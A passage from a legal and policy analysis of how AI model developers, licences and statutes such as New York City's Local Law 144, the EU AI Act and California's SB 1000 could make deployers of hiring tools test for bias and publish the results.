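Publicity achieved in hours what might have taken a lawsuit years, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Cursor was famous, its users were programmers, and it had left the model's name where one of them could find it. The makers of an obscure hiring tool would probably attract less attention. The duty was also very easy to meet, since Cursor only had to display a name. VentureBeat suggests Cursor may have kept quiet anyway because investors valued it at nearly $30 billion partly as a research company, and because some customers are wary of Chinese models.

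A missing evaluation is harder to detect. By recording traffic, an outsider might learn which model a ranking tool uses, but not whether the software firm has tested it. If the firm runs the model on its own servers under a new name, the traffic may not even identify the model. Yuskeselieva describes a method, presented at a research conference in 2025, for testing whether one model derives from another by sending questions to both. Its precision was 90% to 95%, so 5% to 10% of the matches it reported were wrong. A match would justify a letter to the firm, but a developer would want more evidence before suspending the firm.

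If the licence requires the firm to publish its report, anyone who knows which model the tool runs on and what its licence requires can notice that the report is missing. A developer that wants test reports should therefore also require firms to name the model. Someone would still have to inspect the records or repeat the test to find out whether a firm tested badly or invented its results.

### Whether any developer has sued

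Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms. Several developers had obvious targets by then. Licences for open image models such as Stable Diffusion almost all prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, but many people used the models to do so. The developers did not sue, but in August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on the licences.

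As of early December 2026, no model developer was publicly known to have sued a licensee or customer to enforce a use restriction or a disclosure duty. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements or arbitration, which leave little public record.

Developers have taken distillation much more seriously. Their terms commonly ban this practice, which here means training a competing model on their model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026)). By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect such breaches (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*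 (2026)).

Even here, Anthropic's public response did not include a lawsuit. Anthropic asked for a coordinated response from companies and government and, as Gizmodo's *Everyone Wants to Build AI Using Someone Else's Work* points out, did not accuse the Chinese companies of anything definitively illegal. *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, an investment firm that wants distillation to remain possible, argues that if Anthropic sued, it would have a strong claim over the fake accounts but could rarely collect on a judgment against companies in China.

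A software firm in Ohio would be easier to sue than a firm that distils a developer's model, but a missing bias report mostly doesn't threaten the developer's own business the way distillation does. If developers have not sued over distillation, the breach that worries them most, they seem unlikely to start with a late test report.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the lack of lawsuits and put more weight on the weakness of the legal claims. They argue that many of these developers are among the largest companies in the world, and that some lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free. Mitchell emphasises money, because lawyers are expensive and a developer that sues can recover only what the other side has. Both explanations are plausible, and Mitchell's applies particularly to small developers. A large developer can afford to sue but may still have little to gain.

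### When skipping the test is cheaper

A calculation with invented figures shows how much enforcement a testing duty needs. Suppose the required test would cost the software firm $40,000. If the firm skips the test and the developer catches it and ends its licence, replacing the model and losing sales will cost it $500,000. A firm guided by cost alone will run the test only if it thinks skipping it carries a more than 8% chance of losing its licence, since 8% of $500,000 is $40,000.

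A threshold of 8% seems fairly easy to reach, but it moves a good deal when the figures change:

| Situation | What the firm saves by breaking the rule | What it loses if caught | Chance of penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $40,000 | $500,000 | Over 8% |
| The developer supplies a ready-made test | $5,000 | $500,000 | Over 1% |
| Publishing the results would probably lead to $60,000 in legal costs | $100,000 | $500,000 | Over 20% |
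| The firm can easily switch to another model | $40,000 | $50,000 | Over 80% |
| The firm publishes an invented report for $3,000 | $37,000 | $500,000 | Over 7.4% |

The ready-made test is the cheapest improvement, and a developer can provide it without a lawyer. The firm that can switch models easily is the most worrying case, and a developer can do little about it alone. Deterring an invented report takes about the same chance of a penalty as in the original example, but the developer will find an invented report much harder to detect because it may look fine, while a missing one is obvious to anyone who looks.

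The calculation applies best to a firm that knows about the duty and is looking for reasons to put it off. Some firms will test because their engineers think it is right or because a large customer insists. Others will never read the licence, so a higher penalty will make no difference to them.

### Who pays for enforcement

The chance of a penalty depends on whether the developer enforces its terms, which could cost it more than it gains. Suppose the developer would spend $150,000 investigating and suing the software firm, and would lose $50,000 in fees when the firm moved to another model. It would probably win only nominal damages, and the lawsuit might add $20,000 to the value of its reputation for responsibility. Suing would therefore leave the developer about $180,000 worse off.

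Suppose the lawsuit produces a report that leads the firm to correct a bias affecting 10,000 applicants. If the correction is worth $100 to each of them on average, they gain $1 million. The lawsuit's total benefits far exceed its costs, but it isn't worth bringing for the developer, the only party likely to sue. The developer can't recover its costs from the people who benefit, because anyone can read the report for free once it is public. The copyright holders in the Vizio case faced the same problem.

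If a court held that a testing duty was binding, every other developer could put one in its own licence without having paid for the case. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for another to sue first.

A developer can enforce a testing duty on an API customer without a lawsuit by suspending the customer's account, which mainly costs the developer that customer's fees. Enforcement is therefore most expensive for open-weight models, which often bring the developer no fees.

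The software firm can work this out as well. If the developer notices 40% of missing reports but acts on only 10% of them, the chance of a penalty is 4%. That is half the chance required in the original example, so a firm guided by cost alone would skip the test.

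## Statutes that make deployers evaluate and report

A statute can assign enforcement to a public authority, which can bring a case even if it would not profit from it. It can also bind an employer that never agreed to a licence. New York City already requires employers to audit their hiring tools for bias and publish a summary. Few other places go as far. In 2026 the EU postponed its main duties for deployers until December 2027, and Colorado repealed a law on impact assessments about seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

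### New York City's bias audits

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The civil penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the text does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant.

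The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the sample's median in place of the selection rate. This avoids arguments about where to put the cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the top half of the ranking contains 58 men and 42 women, the impact ratio for women is 42% divided by 58%, or about 0.72, which is below the 0.8 set by the four-fifths rule.

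The impact ratio is a crude measure, because the auditor does not have to find out who was qualified. The tool in the earlier example, which recommended equal numbers of men and women but missed most of the qualified women, would get a perfect 1.0. Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the employer might well be breaking other discrimination laws.

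The law's biggest weakness is its definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that interviews whoever a ranking tool puts first must therefore have the tool audited, but an employer that tells its recruiters to give the same ranking and the cover letter equal weight has no such duty. Each employer decides for itself whether its process is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

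The law also binds the employer and leaves out the software firm, because a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. But employers mostly lease these tools, and neither they nor their auditors normally have access to the model or its training data. The employer therefore needs the firm's cooperation, which it would have to secure by contract. (Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942 go further and require particular contract terms.)

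### What 391 employers had published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as job applicants might. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list that consisted mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates but also included leading internship providers. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found, then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

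Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that the researchers judged to comply with the law.

This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students did not find it. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers call this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are in breach, "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

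The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and the law was only about four months old at the time. A later search might find more audits, but the missing ones would pose the same problem.

The results that employers published look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths test. The employers with the fairest tools may have been the most willing to have them audited, but some auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

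A lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to do this, because losing a discrimination case could cost more than $547,500, the city's maximum penalty for one violation over a year. A statute, unlike a licence, could reduce this risk by creating a "safe harbour" that prevents claimants from using a published audit against the employer. That would take useful evidence away from the people the law is meant to help, so it would be better to protect only employers that also fix the problem within a set time.

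An audit done honestly can still leave people out, because the city's rules let auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Results for such small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. Pooling data from several employers would help, and the rules already allow it for employers that use the same tool and contribute their own data.

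The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and none of the reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

### How the city enforced the law

New York's State Comptroller audited how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

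State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had missed. The department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

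On these figures, an employer guided by cost alone could rationally ignore the law. Suppose that skipping the audit saves $40,000, as skipping the test did in the earlier example. Even if the city charged the maximum of $547,500, the employer would comply only if it thought its chance of being fined was above about 7%. If all 17 missed cases were real breaches, the department caught one breach in 18, or under 6%, and that was among companies somebody had reviewed. Most employers probably face a much smaller risk.

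Part of the problem is that the city waits for complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know exists. The Cornell researchers knew of no complaints when they published their study. DCI Consulting reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. More active enforcement would help, but inspectors would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives the ranking. The researchers would change the definition to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and the illustrative clause already takes this approach.

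### Deployers under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are "high-risk". The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal purposes, so the employer is the deployer here too. The software firm is the "provider", because it puts the tool on the market under its own name. Most of the Act's testing duties fall on the provider, which must examine its data for bias and prepare technical documentation. Authorities can see that documentation, but applicants have no general right to it.

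The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's own duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data the employer controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Article 26 does not require the employer to compare results for men and women, or to publish anything about how the tool performs.

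Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. European Commission's *Article 27* requires the deployer to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they might suffer;
- how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

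This assessment is closer to a forecast than a test. The deployer has to identify the risk that the tool will disadvantage women, but it can do so from the provider's information, without testing the tool on any résumés. It can also rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. It has to update the assessment when it considers that something has changed, but does not have to repeat it every year.

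Most private employers are exempt from the duty to carry out an assessment. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all the high-risk uses in the Act's main list. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 of the Act gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services. A private hospital that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would therefore probably need an assessment, while a supermarket using the same tool would not.

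The deployer sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. Article 27 does not require publication, but public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. That part of the database is public for most systems, including hiring tools. Other deployers may register voluntarily, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 6*. A rejected applicant could read a summary from a city council but probably not from the private hospital.

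None of these duties applies yet to hiring tools. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The omnibus left Article 26 unchanged but made Article 27 slightly easier to satisfy, by letting deployers refer to a data-protection assessment they have already done or include the relevant parts of it.

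Some tools may be exempt for longer. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later sales of the same model, so a software firm could launch its ranking tool in November 2027 and sell it to new private employers for years, provided it didn't significantly change the design. Few firms would leave a product based on a language model unchanged for that long, but they could dispute whether each change was "significant". Abraham and Bucknall give a similar warning about undefined triggers in other rules.

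The omnibus also makes some bias tests easier to run lawfully. EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but expressly creates no duty to look for them. The deployer must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. An employer in the EU that relied on Article 4a could not safely follow paragraph 4 of the illustrative clause, because that paragraph lets the licensor demand the full test record for three years. The narrower version suggested for the hospital would avoid this problem.

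### What Colorado removed

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than Article 27 by requiring private employers to assess high-risk systems every year. It would not have made the assessments public, although the attorney general could have requested them. The Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation and notes that a bipartisan committee had recommended it.

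Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, including hiring. It drops the earlier law's impact assessments and focuses on notices, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. An employer will have to tell applicants about its ranking tool but will not have to check whether it is biased. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

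The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When Polis signed it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it. As of December 2026, no Colorado AI statute requires employers to evaluate their hiring tools, and this one will not require it either.

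### Laws aimed at model developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published evaluations only from companies that train the most powerful models, those that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, amended to bring it closer to California's law, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

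SB 53 uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, so the company that deploys a model under that law is usually its developer. The employer has no duties under either law, and the software firm is far below the computing threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly one twenty-millionth of the threshold.

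The developer's published assessments would not help applicants much either, because they concern catastrophic risk. California defines this as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A tool that ranks women too low does not meet that definition, however many women it affects.

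| Law | Who must act | What they must evaluate | Who sees the results | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race or ethnicity, every year | The public, in summary | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Anyone using a high-risk system professionally | No set test, but they must monitor the system | The provider and authorities, if a problem appears | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | No; 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
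| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Likely effects on fundamental rights, before first use | The regulator; the public sees summaries from public authorities | Mostly left to member states | No; 2 December 2027 for hiring tools |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools for consequential decisions | No required impact assessment | No assessment to see | Up to $20,000 per violation | No; due 1 January 2027 |
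| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic risks | The public, in summary | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic risks | The public, in summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No; 1 January 2027 |

### Whether to regulate the software firm directly

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, consider whether laws should also bind downstream developers such as the software firm. The case for this is that people who modify a model can make it more dangerous, sometimes by accident. For instance, a developer might train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and someone else could then fine-tune the refusals away. Rules that bind only the original developer would achieve little in that situation,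 and that developer could not have predicted every modification.

The main argument against such statutes is that downstream developers are so numerous and varied that one set of duties would suit few of them. They range from hobbyists to large corporations, work all over the world, and grow in number every year. Compliance costs would fall hardest on the smallest developers, and some developers would not know enough about the underlying model to find the risks they had created.

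Governments could instead make the original developer responsible, for example by requiring it to add safeguards or limit what others may modify. Williams and colleagues warn that the regulator might then have no direct power over someone who removed the safeguards, and that a cautious developer might forbid harmless modifications. A lighter option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, but this may do too little about serious risks. They recommend guidance first, and rules for original developers that also address later modifications. They would have governments impose duties directly on downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

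This order makes sense for chemical weapons, where the original developer's safeguards matter a lot. It is less convincing for hiring, where fairness depends heavily on what the firm and the employer do with the model. The objection about numbers is also weaker if the law covers only people who sell or use hiring tools, since most people who fine-tune models do neither. Cost is less of a problem for a firm with many customers. A $40,000 test spread over 200 employers comes to $200 each, whereas a duty on employers alone could make each one pay for its own test.

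The AI Act takes roughly this approach by making whoever sells a high-risk system responsible for testing it, whether or not they modified the model inside. Employers should keep some duties, because only they know how their recruiters use the ranking.

### Powers that a contract lacks

A statute solves several problems that a licence cannot. It binds an employer even if the software firm left the flow-down clause out of its contract, and it also binds a firm that downloaded a copy of the model without its licence. The authority can impose a penalty without proving that the missing report caused anyone a financial loss. The AI Act can also apply to a software firm outside the EU that sells its tool to employers there.

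Inspection powers may matter even more. A developer using the illustrative clause can ask for test records and sue if they do not arrive. Under powers added in the omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and demand access to the AI system. It can charge a company that refuses up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers cover only certain systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. National authorities will supervise most other ranking tools and have their own inspection powers. Equality bodies, which have a reason to read the evidence, can also obtain documents through these authorities.

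New York City's record shows that powers achieve little if nobody uses them. Legislatures can also remove duties, as Colorado did with its impact assessments, so employers that prepared for those early did work the state no longer requires. A developer can drop a licence clause just as easily, but its decision does not release every employer in a state. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU member states may still adopt laws more favourable to workers when employers use AI. A country could therefore try to add a compulsory bias test, though it might have to establish that job applicants count as workers.

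Self-classification is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. New York City doesn't collect audits centrally, so a missing report doesn't show whether an employer is exempt or in breach. A law could require every employer that uses software to score applicants to file either a test report or a signed explanation of why it is exempt. Inspectors could then start with the explanations, and an employer that filed nothing would clearly be in breach.

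The AI Act contains part of this idea. If a provider believes its system is exempt from the high-risk rules even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list, it must still register the system and document its reasoning. A firm selling a ranking tool would probably not be able to claim this exemption, because the Act does not allow it for systems that profile people. The omnibus removed from the register the short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, but the public can see only which exemption the provider has claimed.

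## Laws and public buyers that require contract clauses

A legislature can also require a contract term and have private companies pass it along the supply chain. The authorities then don't have to find every software firm that builds on a model, because the developer must bind its licensees to the term. California tried this with a rule about labels on AI-generated images, but dropped the required term about eight weeks after the rule took effect.

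### California's rule on hidden labels

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, enacted in 2024) requires developers of generative AI to label the images, video and audio their systems produce. The label, called a "latent disclosure", is machine-readable data in the file that records the developer's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. Developers must also provide a free tool that checks files for these labels. The duty to label does not cover text, so it would not apply to a tool that ranks job applicants.

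Labels achieve little if licensees can remove them. Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces the Act's original rule, which made a developer that licensed its system "require by contract" that the licensee keep the system able to add the label. If the developer knew that a licensee had disabled this feature, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. For example, if a developer knew that an advertising agency had deleted the labelling code from a licensed image generator, it would have had to end the licence even if the agency was its best customer. Under an ordinary licence, the developer could have overlooked the breach.

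This rule was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but an amendment signed in October 2025 postponed it to 2 August 2026, according to LexBlog. Another amendment, SB 1000, replaced the rule on 30 September 2026, effective immediately. Guides from August 2026, such as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), describe a contract term that the state no longer requires.

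Companies that distribute open models had campaigned against compulsory revocation. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs argued that open-source licences are meant to be permanent, because people cannot safely build on code that its owner might withdraw. They proposed that developers should only have to notify users of their duties.

In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) replied that permissive licences such as MIT let people who redistribute the work add their own terms. Anyone who breaks the GPL already loses their rights under it, and the GPL forbids people to distribute a program if they can't satisfy both the licence and their other legal obligations. Kühn also pointed out that GitHub had not named any AI system that the law would prevent people from distributing.

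Kühn is probably right that a developer could add a revocation term to the licence for its next model. But it could not add one for people who already hold a model under Apache 2.0, as Ai2 found with its own licence. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a commentary on an August draft, accepts much of Kühn's account but adds that the draft assumed a developer could stop a whole chain of later recipients from republishing a model by ending one licence. Open licences exist to prevent developers from doing this.

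The legislature largely adopted the companies' proposal. Under the final text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the procedure has four steps:

1. When a developer licenses its system, it must notify the licensee of the licensee's duties under the Act.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a notice.
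3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and distributing it, and to report to the developer which it did.
4. If the report does not arrive, or the licensee admits that it has done neither, the developer must report the licensee to the state's attorney general.

The developer does not have to monitor its licensees. The Act now applies to more developers, because SB 1000 removed a threshold of one million monthly users (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and similar devices, but the sentence on daily counting does not mention licensees. A licensee that ignores a notice might therefore owe only $5,000, unless its modifications make it a developer too.

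### Whether this design could carry a testing duty

California could require makers of hiring tools to publish bias reports, and enforce the duty with the same procedure. The developer of the AI model behind a tool would tell the tool's maker about the duty. If the developer learned that the maker had not published a report, it would have to send the maker a notice or end its access to the model. The maker would then have to publish a report or withdraw the tool. If it did neither, the developer would report it to the attorney general.

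This would solve several problems with a private licence. The duty would come from the statute, so it would not depend on whether private terms are enforceable, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. Acting would also cost the developer much less. In the earlier example, suing the firm left the developer about $180,000 worse off, whereas sending a notice and forwarding the case might take a few hours. The developer could also act without dropping a paying customer, although the customer would be unlikely to welcome it.

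However, the procedure works better for labels than for tests. An image generator can already add labels when the licensee receives it, so the licensee complies by not removing that feature. A firm might restore deleted code within 96 hours, but it could not design and run a proper bias test in that time. The 30 days in the illustrative clause would be more realistic for a test.

Anyone can also use the free tool to check an image for a label, but judging a test report takes expertise. The law should not make the developer decide whether a test was good enough, and it would be better to leave that to the authority or an independent tester.

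A more serious weakness is that the developer has no duty to monitor. It has to act only on what it already knows, so a developer that never asks about test reports would never have to send a notice. The state could fix this by requiring every maker of a hiring tool to send the model's developer a link to its current test report by a set date. The developer would then know which of its declared hiring customers had missed the date, without inspecting how anyone uses the model.

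Websites that host models could provide a further check. According to *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, from 1 January 2027 the Act will forbid them to knowingly offer a generative system that does not add labels. SB 1000 did not change that provision. The commentary predicts that the websites will use automatic filters or demand a signed assurance from whoever uploads a model, instead of examining each model carefully. If websites also demanded signed assurances about test reports, an authority could at least act on a false statement when nobody had run the test. But this check would not cover a firm that fine-tunes a model privately and sells only the rankings, because it uploads nothing.

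### Who gets information from whom

Most other laws that dictate contract terms give a customer rights against its supplier. A developer that wants test results from a deployer is the supplier, so it needs rights against its customer.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the most familiar law that requires contract clauses. An employer that uses the ranking tool is the "controller" because it decides why and how to use applicants' personal data, and the software firm that handles the data on its behalf is the "processor". Under Article 28(3)(h), their contract must require the firm to give the employer all the information needed to show that the firm meets its duties under that article, and to allow audits and inspections by the employer or an auditor the employer chooses.

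Article 28 also requires a processor to pass its data-protection duties on to any further processor by contract. If the firm sends résumés to a developer's API, the developer normally becomes a further processor, and the firm remains liable to the employer if the developer fails to meet those duties. Regulators can fine both a controller and a processor for lacking a proper contract, so both have a reason to include the clause, whereas the parties to a model licence have no such shared incentive.

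The audit concerns data protection, though, so the employer could complete it without learning whether the tool misses qualified women. The chain of contracts also excludes the model's developer if the firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the developer then receives no personal data and has no obligations under Article 28.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to requiring testing. Article 30 lists terms that a bank must include in its contracts with technology suppliers. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its appointed auditors and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also require the supplier to cooperate in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers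 on live systems.

A bank that relied on a developer's API to detect fraud could therefore need the developer's help with such a test. A law can thus require private contracts to include a duty to take part in testing. But the bank's test concerns security, and the findings go to the bank and the authorities, not the public. A tool that ranks the bank's job applicants would probably not support a critical function, so the stricter terms would not apply to it.

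Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act is the most relevant to the ranking tool. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the software firm, as the tool's "provider", must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model can't avoid the duty just by choosing an open licence.

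Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these will apply to hiring tools from December 2027 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

The software firm needs this information because the Act makes it responsible for a product it only partly understands. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with development and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for makers of recruitment systems. Their example is a system that uses other companies' general-purpose models to read résumés, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They warn that missing information about those models can prevent the system's maker from gathering the evidence it needs. The employer then also knows little about the system and will struggle to oversee it, and applicants suffer the consequences.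 Downloading the models' weights does not solve this, because a developer can release them without making clear how the model reaches its answers.

The AI Act does not settle how information should pass from the developer to the firm when several companies stand between them. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, compares two arrangements. In the first, which the wording of Article 25(4) suggests, the firm makes an agreement with every supplier. But a firm that rents a model from a cloud company may have no contract with the model's developer, and may not be able to identify the suppliers of every component. Schnurr therefore prefers the second arrangement, a chain in which the firm asks the cloud company for information and the cloud company asks the developer.

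The chain is more practical, but it has the same weakness as any flow-down arrangement. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) gives little detail on what companies further up the chain owe each other, and calls for official guidance.

Schnurr would also limit what suppliers owe. The firm should request only information it needs for a specific duty under the Act, and a supplier should be able to rule out high-risk uses in its terms. Article 25(2) already allows this when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then provide technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may make that change. Article 25(4) contains no such exception.

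Schnurr worries that developers might otherwise withhold useful models from fields such as medicine. But if every leading developer added a sentence ruling out high-risk uses, a firm making a hiring tool would have to do without their help or choose a weaker model. Schnurr would not let suppliers rely on such a sentence if they had marketed their models for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted those uses, which would prevent the worst abuses. The paper is part of a project that received support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others, and both companies have an interest in keeping suppliers' duties narrow.

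| Law | Who gets the information | Who supplies it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1000 | The developer, then the attorney general if the licensee does not comply | The licensee | Whether the licensee repaired the system or stopped using it |
| GDPR, Article 28(3)(h) | The customer that controls the personal data | The supplier that processes it | Compliance with data-protection duties |
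| DORA, Article 30 | The financial firm, its auditors and its regulator | The technology supplier | Security and reliability |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | The maker of a high-risk system | Suppliers of its models and other components | Whatever the maker needs to comply with the Act |

Only California's law sends information from the licensee to the developer, and the licensee has to report only after something has gone wrong.

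Article 25(4) could still help a developer that wants a firm's test results. It forces the two sides to negotiate, so a developer that has to hand over its own documentation could ask for the results in return. Schnurr observes that each side knows things the other doesn't, and that the firm understands how the model behaves in its particular use. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and those terms could include a two-way exchange of test results. Even then, the public might see little, because Schnurr expects companies to share performance data and test procedures in confidence.

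### How a rule for customers changes what suppliers sign

A customer's legal duties can change its supplier's contract even if the law never mentions the supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in British finance. The paper focuses mainly on agentic AI, meaning systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. It calls a company that adapts a model the "deployer" and the regulated business that uses the adapted model the "user", so in the hiring example the deployer would be the software firm.

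The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the firms it regulates to make suppliers of important outsourced work agree to disclose developments that could seriously affect their service, cooperate with the FCA, and give the firm, its auditors and the FCA access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers.

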